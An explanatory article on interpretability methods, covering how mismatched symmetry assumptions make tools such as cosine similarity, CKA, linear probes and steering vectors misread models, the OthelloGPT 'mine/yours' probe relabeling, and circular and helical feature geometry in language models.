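# Mismatched invariance assumptions between interpretability tools and the models they analyze

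## What does it mean for an analysis tool to assume a symmetry?

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network represents internally and how it computes its outputs. This involves far too many numbers to compare one by one, so every interpretability tool simplifies. For example, one common measure compares the directions of two vectors but ignores their lengths, and another procedure averages over all the words of a text, which discards their order. Each simplification assumes that the discarded difference doesn't matter to the network either. In mathematical terms, the tool assumes a symmetry. Networks have their own symmetries, which follow partly from the design of their layers. If the tool's symmetries don't match the network's, the tool can give a clear but wrong account of what the network represents or computes.

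### Activations and the tools that read them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines it with weights fixed by training, and outputs another vector. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input. Most large language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the stream's update as a sum: an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, adds its output to the stream, and then a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately, adds its own.

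A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from a model's activations. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to activations to change the model's behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Probes rely on the same idea, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has coordinates. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers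 often read it as one concept.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding one from a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. In a well-known variant, Meng and colleagues add noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then copy in activations from a noise-free run, one layer and position at a time, and record how much of the prediction returns. Patching is also a standard way to look for a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers think carries out one task. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of Wang and colleagues, who used patching to find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

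### Invariance, equivariance and symmetry

A quantity is invariant under a transformation if the transformation leaves it unchanged. The length of a vector, for instance, is invariant under rotation. A quantity is equivariant if transforming the input changes the quantity in a predictable way. In symbols, f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the known transformation of the output that corresponds to T. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. The function tanh, which some networks apply to each coordinate, is equivariant under sign flips because flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) uses the same example for changes to a network's weights.

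A symmetry is a set of transformations under which a model or a tool is invariant or equivariant. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses sets that form a group, meaning that applying two of the transformations in succession gives another member of the set and every member has an inverse. For example, the rotations of an equilateral triangle by 0, 120 and 240 degrees form a group.

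Whether a transformation preserves a model's output, and how we can tell, depends largely on what it acts on. Reordering the answer options of a multiple-choice question changes the input, and whether the model's answer stays the same depends on what the model learned, so this has to be tested. Rotating the activations at one layer, while leaving everything after that layer alone, will usually change the output, because training fitted the later weights to the unrotated vectors. For changes to the weights, algebra can sometimes show whether the output stays the same for every possible input. The simplest case in the survey by Zhao and colleagues is to swap two neurons in a hidden layer together with all their incoming and outgoing connections. This reorders the stored numbers, but the network still computes exactly the same function. A change of this kind is called a function-preserving reparameterization.

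The symmetries of tools are less visible. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is invariant under rescaling because its formula divides by the vectors' lengths. An SAE's symmetry comes from its training loss, which adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the size of the active entries. Rotating all the activations, and the SAE's matrices to match, leaves this loss unchanged, so it doesn't favor the axes in which the network stores its numbers. The assumption may also lie in the procedure alone. A researcher who adds the same steering vector at every token position assumes that the vector means the same thing at each position.

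### Too much and too little invariance

A tool has too much invariance if it ignores differences that affect what the network computes, and too little if it reacts to differences that don't.

A tool that assumes too much invariance produces errors that do not look noisy or borderline. Suppose a model treats cases A and B differently, but the tool's first step makes them identical. The tool will then give the same answer for both. Repeating the measurement or adding data will not expose the error, because every example goes through the same first step. To detect the difference, the researcher needs evidence from outside the tool, such as the model's behavior on A and on B.

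Too little invariance is easier to catch, at least in principle. A researcher can rewrite the weights in a way that provably preserves the function, run the tool again and check whether its output changes. Drawing on recent work on symmetry, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that when two internal descriptions produce the same behavior, any change in the explanation comes from the interpreter's choice of representation. Such a change is therefore not evidence about the model. A researcher who never runs this check may report an arbitrary detail of how the weights are stored as a discovery.

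Tools are often designed to ignore a difference. A tool whose result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates is suitable for someone who only wants to know whether an activation contains a piece of information. The mistake is to then read the result as a statement about what the network does with that activation. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, define interpretability itself by four symmetries. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* objects that this leaves open how violating a symmetry causes an actual method to fail. A two-dimensional example shows one way this happens.

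### A worked example with ReLU

ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers, replaces each negative coordinate with zero and leaves the others alone. Suppose a tiny network applies ReLU to a two-number activation and then adds up the coordinates. ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both sums are 1. Rotating both activations by 45 degrees before the ReLU turns them into (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0). ReLU then leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into (0, 0), so the sums are 1.41 and 0.

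| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation A | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Activation B | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Length of each | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Angle between A and B | 180° | 180° |
| Output for A | 1 | 1.41 |
| Output for B | 1 | 0 |

A tool built on lengths and angles gives identical readings in the two columns, even though the network gives A and B the same output in the first column and different outputs in the second. The tool therefore has too much invariance to detect this change.

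The same tool also assumes too little symmetry, as the left-hand column shows. A and B point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible score, but the network gives the same output for both. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates. Swapping them turns A into B and leaves the sum unchanged, but the angle between an activation and its swapped version can be anything from 0 to 180 degrees.

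### What reads the activation next

The rotation did damage in this example because a ReLU came next. Suppose instead that the next step is linear and multiplies the two coordinates by 2 and 1, then adds them. It gives 1 and −1 on the unrotated activations, but 2.83 and −2.83 on the rotated ones. Rotating the weights (2, 1) by the same 45 degrees, to (0.71, 2.12), restores the outputs to 1 and −1. This repair works for every activation and every rotation. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, shows it in a few lines of code that multiply the activation by a rotation matrix and the next weight matrix by the rotation's transpose, so that the two cancel. Han distinguishes this paired change, which preserves the function, from a rotation of the activations alone, which in general does not.

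In the ReLU case, no change to the later weights can restore the original outputs, as a third activation, (−2, 2), shows. Without the rotation, ReLU turns (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) into (0, 1) and (0, 2), and the network's outputs are 1 and 2. With the rotation, both activations land on the negative half of the first axis and ReLU sends both to (0, 0), so every later layer receives the same input for both.

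In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible matrices A have a partner B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x, given a function σ. The next weight matrix can then undo B. If σ is the identity, so that the layer is linear, every invertible matrix qualifies. For ReLU, only matrices that reorder the coordinates and rescale each by a positive factor qualify.

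They also tried it on a five-layer image classifier with an accuracy of about 87 percent. They transformed the activations just before one of the ReLUs, either by a random reordering and rescaling or by a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data, so that these layers could compensate for the change. After this retraining, the network had lost significantly less accuracy from the reordering and rescaling than from the rotation.

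Other functions allow different changes. The first three rows below follow Godfrey and colleagues, and the last two are based on examples from Zhao and colleagues.

| What the activation meets next | Changes that later weights can undo |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible linear map |
| ReLU | Reordering the coordinates, positive rescaling of each |
| Sigmoid, which squeezes each coordinate between 0 and 1 | Reordering the coordinates |
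| Tanh | Reordering the coordinates, flipping signs |
| A function that changes only the length of the vector | Any rotation |

A transformer contains several of these situations at once. Its layers read the residual stream through linear maps, usually after a normalization step such as RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its overall size. Rotation does not alter that size. *ARO* (2026) accordingly states that a coordinated rotation of every matrix touching the residual stream leaves the function of the transformer exactly unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked this on a model with 200 million parameters, multiplying a random rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream and its transpose into every matrix that writes to it. The loss, about 3.02 to begin with, rose on average by an amount far smaller than the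 variation between training runs with different random seeds. Their normalization had a single scale for all coordinates. In practice RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and Han points out that a general rotation does not pass through these gains unharmed. (Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix beforehand removes the obstacle.)

Symmetries can also change within a few operations inside a single block. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method that rotates activations so that they can be stored with fewer bits. Attention only takes weighted sums of its value vectors, the vectors it carries from one position to another, so according to the paper a rotation of them folds into the weight matrices on either side and adds no computation at run time. At the hidden layer of the feed-forward block, a nonlinear function prevents the rotation from folding into the preceding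 matrix. The inverse still folds into the following matrix, but the rotation itself remains as an extra multiplication every time the model runs. A tool that is safe to use on value vectors can therefore mislead when applied to the hidden layer.

### Both mismatches in one language model

Han measured both faults on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters. In the first experiment, Han compared activations using squared distance, centered kernel alignment (CKA), and a normalized-Gram loss. CKA is a similarity score between 0 and 1 computed from the inner products between examples. The normalized-Gram loss measures how far apart the two tables of inner products are after rescaling. Both depend only on inner products, so both are invariant under rotation.

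Han rotated activations from the model's twelfth layer by increasing amounts and compared them with the originals. The squared distance rose from 0 to about 700,000 per example, even though the next layer could compensate for the rotation, so squared distance has too little invariance. CKA stayed at 1 and the normalized-Gram loss at 0, to within machine precision, because rotation by definition doesn't affect either measure.

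The trouble with CKA appeared when Han used it as a training target. Han replaced the weights of all the model's layers with random ones, keeping only the embeddings that translate tokens into vectors and back, and trained the layers until their activations matched the original model's by CKA. The score reached 0.999, but the model was useless. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about three million times the original's, and its next-token predictions almost never matched. Training on the original's outputs alone brought perplexity to within 2 percent of the original model's, while CKA reached only 0.894.

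Han's explanation is that the activations had acquired the right geometry, but in coordinates that the output layer could not use. This is plausible given the arithmetic of the ReLU example, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. The CKA training matched activations only at the last token of each text. In a related run, Han found that even matching the outputs at the last token alone left perplexity more than 700 times too high, so some of the damage may come from the positions that training left out rather than from rotation. Rotating the trained activations back onto the originals and measuring how much of the model's performance returned would separate the two causes.

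## Does a failed linear probe show that a model's code is nonlinear?

A linear probe can also fail because of its labels, since the researcher decides which situations get the same label. The best-known case is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In 2022, linear probes failed to recover the state of the board from its activations, and the researchers concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. A year later, other researchers changed the labels and trained nearly perfect linear probes on the same model.

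### The original experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and black moves first. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the other color, so one move can change discs far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later analysis of the model, gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. The model's input is only the sequence of squares played, such as D3, E3, with no disc colors or description of the board.

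Training reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93 percent to 0.01 percent. Memorizing games could not explain this. When Li and colleagues removed all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 percent it got wrong on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of ReLUs got only 1.7 percent wrong. Its error rate stayed above 25 percent on the untrained network, so its success depended on something the model had learned.

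Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They picked a disc, changed the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified it as the opposite color, and let the model continue its computation. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the altered board's N legal moves and counted the wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the model represents the board state and that this representation appears "nonlinear in an essential way".

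If the model's code were nonlinear, steering vectors and SAEs, which rely on features being directions, would have missed the most important thing in this model. After the linear probes failed, a skeptic could even argue, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, that a model with such tangled internal states has not learned to represent the board at all.

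### Mine and yours

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes individual neurons whose activity indicated that the model encodes discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Some fired on every second move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held the current player's.

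Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, accordingly labeled each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the color of the player about to move. They used the original model's weights and trained probes at successive points in the residual stream, with these accuracies in percent:

| Point in the stream | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
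|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The last column is probably one layer ahead of the others. Point 0 should be the stream before any layer has acted. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares only 76.8 percent of the time there, which rules out 90.9 percent on the harder three-way task. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copy of the model and got almost the same series, starting with 90.8 percent after the first layer. The offset doesn't affect the conclusion. In their replication, absolute colors gave 75.7 percent after the first layer and 74.9 percent after the last, while relative colors gave 99.5 percent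 after the last.

Nanda and colleagues also repeated the intervention test on 1,000 cases. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. The average number of errors was 2.72 without intervention, 0.12 with the original nonlinear edit and 0.10 with this addition. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The two methods flip discs about equally well, so the test doesn't show that the nonlinear edit was wrong. On any single move the turn is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white also changes whose disc it is.

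### Why absolute colors defeat a linear probe

Consider one occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let b be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then b = m × t:

| Whose disc (m) | Whose turn (t) | Color (b) |
|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | black (+1) | black (+1) |
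| mine (+1) | white (−1) | white (−1) |
| yours (−1) | black (+1) | white (−1) |
| yours (−1) | white (−1) | black (+1) |

Suppose the activations represent m and t along two separate directions. A linear probe for color computes a score w₁m + w₂t + c and predicts "black" if the score is positive. The scores for the two black rows, w₁ + w₂ + c and −w₁ − w₂ + c, must both be positive, so their sum, 2c, must be positive. The scores for the two white rows, w₁ − w₂ + c and −w₁ + w₂ + c, must both be negative, so their sum, which is also 2c, must be negative. Since 2c can't be both, no linear probe can classify all four rows correctly.

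The linear probe learns nothing about color here. If the four rows are equally common, b is uncorrelated with both m and t, so the usual training loss is lowest when both weights are zero. A hand-picked line can get three of the four rows right, but this is unrelated to the 75 percent in the accuracy table, which includes empty squares. A nonlinear probe needs only two ReLUs to compute b, because ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1 equals b in every row. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had learned a combination of this kind.

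If the turn is fixed, the formula reduces b to m or −m, so a linear probe should work even with absolute colors. Nanda's experiments support this prediction. Nanda trained one probe on odd moves only and another on even moves only. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other.

The original linear probe was therefore too invariant. It applied the same weights at every move, which assumes that the model stores a color the same way regardless of whose turn it is. But if a disc stays black for ten moves, m changes sign ten times even though the disc's label stays the same.

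The rules of the game make m more useful than b. If all discs change color and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. This swap leaves m unchanged and reverses b, so a model that only has to predict legal moves can do without b. Consistent with this, Hazineh and colleagues found that almost all attention heads (the units that fetch information from earlier positions) in the model's third and fourth layers attend either to the current player's past moves or to the opponent's. Such a head only has to look at every second position, whichever color is playing.

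### What the 75 percent measured

An accuracy of 75 percent might suggest that the model stores most of the board linearly in absolute colors. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by comparing probe scores with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy that a predictor reaches from a few simple facts about the input, without the model. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

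(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Always guessing the most common class gives 0.46. Garg's main floor uses which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but does not compute any flips. This floor is about 0.80, so the headroom measures what a probe recovers about the flips.

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
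|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With absolute colors, the linear probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips. Garg also found that adding the activations to a linear predictor that already had the placement facts lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for absolute colors and raised it by 18 points for relative colors. The absolute probe's 75 percent accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model encodes a black-and-white board partly linearly. The relative probe does recover most of what the flips add.

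These shares depend on the choice of floor, and a predictor that roughly estimated the flips would set a higher one. Garg also trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies used, which probably explains why the nonlinear probe reached only 0.89.

Garg's floors show the same labeling problem on a smaller scale, without neural activations. The placement facts record who placed a disc relative to the player about to move. From them, a linear predictor reaches 0.76 for absolute colors and 0.80 for relative ones, while the best nonlinear predictors reach 0.80 and 0.81. The linear predictor probably falls further behind on absolute colors because they again require multiplying by the turn.

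### Which of the original claims survived

The claim that the model holds a board state is now stronger, since a linear probe has much less capacity than a nonlinear one to work out the board by itself. Later studies also confirmed that linear probes for black and white do badly. But the claim that the representation is nonlinear did not hold up. Li and colleagues had shown that one particular set of labels was not a linear function of the activations, which can be true whether or not the model uses a linear code.

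Specialists disagreed about how to interpret the evidence available in 2022. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of linear features. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper and later the 2023 one, had expected the code itself to be nonlinear.

Whether a code looks linear depends on the labels, so one could object that clever enough labels would make any code look linear. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this objection. A neuron in a physics model that stored squared distance would be nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. The new Othello labels leave little room for choosing labels to make the code look linear, because a single rule that depends only on the turn covers all 64 squares, and the new probe has exactly as many weights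 as the old one. Intervening along the new probe's directions also changes the model's moves as predicted, which relabeling alone would not guarantee.

The model could still have a second code for the board besides the relative one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by removing the probe's directions from the activations and training a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, which is chance level for three classes. This rules out a second linear code, but not a nonlinear one.

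A successful linear probe also does not prove that the model uses what the probe finds. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board linearly from a one-layer model, but editing the board representation did not change the model's moves in the expected way. In the full model, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may also have ways of finding moves that don't use the board. Edits to the board still worked in these late positions, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits.

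The relabeling also works in chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on 16 million human games and used separate linear probes for white's moves and black's moves, so each probe saw only one player's turns. The best probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, against about 75 percent on an untrained network. When Karvonen deleted a piece by subtracting its direction from the model's activations, 92 percent of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 41 percent without the edit. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on chess models had succeeded only with relative labels.

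In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used absolute labels to probe their own chess models and found that in most of them the extracted boards had no causal role in the predictions. The labels may not be the cause, because the probes read the last layer, and Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to the last two layers of OthelloGPT had no effect on its moves, even though probes there were close to their best accuracy.

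### Structure among the linear directions

An ordinary linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and doesn't specify how they are related. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. A linear map turns the activation into a matrix B, and the score for a given square and state is rᵀBf. The probe is still linear, because every score depends linearly on the activation through B, but its 192 directions are all built from the same square vectors, state vectors and linear map.

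It reached 99 percent accuracy with 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, which is 57.5 percent of the ordinary probe's parameters. A standard low-rank compression of the ordinary probe to the same size reached only 85 percent, so low rank alone doesn't explain the reduction in parameters. The square vectors also reflect the board's layout. About 60 percent of a square's nearest neighbors among these vectors are also its neighbors on the board, considerably more than in a control where random codes replaced the model's activations.

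Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself stores squares and colors separately. With 64 numbers per square, their probe is large enough to simply re-express the ordinary probe. Its factors are also not unique, because a change to the linear map can cancel a change to the square vectors and leave every score the same.

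## What goes wrong when a concept is assumed to be a single direction?

OthelloGPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear until researchers changed the labels, after which one direction for each square and state was enough. Changing the labels does not always reduce a concept to single directions. Several language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, so no single direction leads from every month to the next. Tools that assume one direction per concept still return a result in such cases, but it can be badly wrong.

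### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adopts Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak form, which holds that some are. One counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can reply that it never covered that feature. The survey therefore proposes stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time and naming the model, layer and dataset. Researchers should also say whether they claim only that a linear probe can read the feature, or that the model uses it as well.

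Many researchers assume the hypothesis without testing it. The survey counts 447 papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and a substantial fraction of the literature uses the hypothesis mainly to justify linear probes, SAEs or steering vectors.

Steering requires more than the existence of a direction. Let c(x) be the value of a concept at activation x, and let v be the concept's vector. Steering with v assumes that

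c(x + αv) = c(x) + α

for every activation x and every strength α. This is an equivariance. If it holds, v has the same effect from any starting point, and doubling v doubles the effect. It also follows that adding v repeatedly never leads back to the start, although twelve steps of one month do.

### Twelve months on a circle

If the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and each later month 30 degrees further counterclockwise, then April is at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The vector from January to July is (−2, 0). If this vector represents "six months later", adding it to any month should give the month on the opposite side of the circle.

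| Start | Correct result | Start plus (−2, 0) | Nearest month by angle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January (1, 0) | July (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | July | 1 |
| April (0, 1) | October (0, −1) | (−2, 1) | June | 2.24 |
| July (−1, 0) | January (1, 0) | (−3, 0) | July | 3 |
| October (0, −1) | April (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | August | 2.24 |

Suppose the months lie on a unit circle, with January at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0). The vector from January to July should mean "six months later", but it works only for January. Adding it to July gives July again, at three times the length. Scaling the vector also fails. Half of it should mean "three months later", but it moves January to the center of the circle, which is equally far from every month. Twice the vector should bring January back to where it started, but it gives (−3, 0).

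The operation that works for every month is a rotation by 180 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−x, −y). "One month later" is a rotation by 30 degrees.

Researchers usually compute a steering vector by averaging over many examples, which makes the problem worse. The twelve differences between each month and the month six months later average to zero. The same is true for a shift of any other number of months, because the shifted months are the same twelve points as the original ones.

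A linear probe would not reveal the problem. The months are the corners of a regular polygon, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the other eleven, and a linear classifier can identify all twelve without error. A linear regression that predicts the month's number, from 1 to 12, would explain 63 percent of the variance, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of a single noisy direction.

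### Circles, helices and other curves in trained models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multi-dimensional features that no change of axes can split into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the directions in which the result varied most. In both models, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

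Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral answered 125 and 31 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 10 and 8 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them. In Llama and Mistral, they moved the activation's point on the circle to a different day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation did. When they moved the point to positions throughout the circle's plane in Mistral, its angle determined which day the model treated as the starting day.

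Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit sums as points on a helix, a curve that advances along an axis while circling around it. The circular part repeats with fixed periods. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from Llama 3.1 8B. A number's position on the circle with period 10, for example, gives its last digit.

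Adding a fixed vector correctly shifts numbers along the straight part of a helix but not around the circular part. In a simplified helix with period 10, the number n lies at (n, cos 36n°, sin 36n°). The vector from 0 to 5 is (5, −2, 0). Adding it to the position of 5 gives (10, −3, 0), but 10 is actually at (10, 1, 0). The first coordinate is correct for 10, but the other two point in the direction for a last digit of 5.

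In the third example, a linear probe performs well even though the representation is a curve. Some texts, such as old emails, have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts them must recognize when the next word won't fit on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe on its activations predicted the number of characters since the last line break, explaining 98.5 percent of the variance (R² = 0.985). But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of its variation took six dimensions. They explain the curve as a compromise, because a separate direction for each count would use too many dimensions, while a straight line would leave neighboring counts too hard to tell apart.

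Two experiments confirmed that the model uses this curve. The first used a text with 50-character lines, where 42 characters of the current line were already taken and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the activation's position within the six dimensions with the average position for other counts was enough to change whether the model broke the line. In the second, deleting the six dimensions harmed predictions considerably only where the next token was a line break.

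| Feature | Models | Shape | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days, months | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Circle | Moving the point on the circle changes the answer |
| Days, months, years | GPT-2 | Circle | None; the model fails the day and month tasks |
| Numbers | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Helix | Changing the periodic parts changes answers in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Character count | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Curve in six dimensions | Replacing the count changes line breaks |

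These results refute the strong form of the hypothesis if "direction" means a single line. They do not yet show how the models calculate with the curves.

### Does the model rotate the circle?

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. The circular geometry of the months suggests that the model would instead rotate the circle halfway.

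They located the addition by searching for a small subspace in which patching has the effect a hypothesis predicts. In layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, the month and the number of months to add were no longer separately available, and the result had appeared. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months then made the model answer "February", with an accuracy close to its normal accuracy on months. When they patched from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model never answered with a month. It gave the predicted total in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14.

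Totals of 3 and 15 stayed distinct, even though both mean March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. The model had evidently not yet wrapped the total around the year. Even when it gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, patching into a sum revealed the correct total in 63 percent of cases.

This is consistent with the interventions on the circle. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token that names the month, and Feucht and colleagues also found the circle there in Llama 3.1 8B. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model therefore seems to store the month on one curve and use other curves for the arithmetic, so a researcher who saw only the circle would have guessed the wrong algorithm.

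The addition itself does use circles, but with the same periods as for ordinary numbers. On the circle with period 10, 8 is at 288 degrees. Adding 6 is a further turn of 216 degrees, to 144 degrees, the position of 4. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary sums and used them to steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the change ten times as large as the original values, which suggests that other parts of the activation also encode the total. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to literal rotation. According to Gurnee and colleagues, some of its attention heads rotate the curve for the character count to line up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset, which lets the model detect how close the end of the line is.

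### Straight lines through a curved space

Assuming a single direction can make steering less reliable when a concept's values lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day of the week and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more probable than any day. This matches the example of the months, where moving halfway along the straight line from January to July leads to the center of the circle.

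Distances between activations also correlated more strongly with distances between the model's output probabilities when measured along the curve than in a straight line. For months, the correlation was 0.89 along the curve and 0.53 in a straight line. For people's ages, it was above 0.99 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line. The result for ages shows that even a quantity that runs from low to high, without forming a cycle, can lie on a strongly bent curve.

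A smooth curve is also an assumption. Wurgaft and colleagues drew theirs through only seven average activations, and the model may never produce activations between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with the same model in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They steered at layer 2, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. The model's behavior changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and rapidly between days. The model was least sensitive to small changes along seven spokes, one for each day, that extended beyond the circle.

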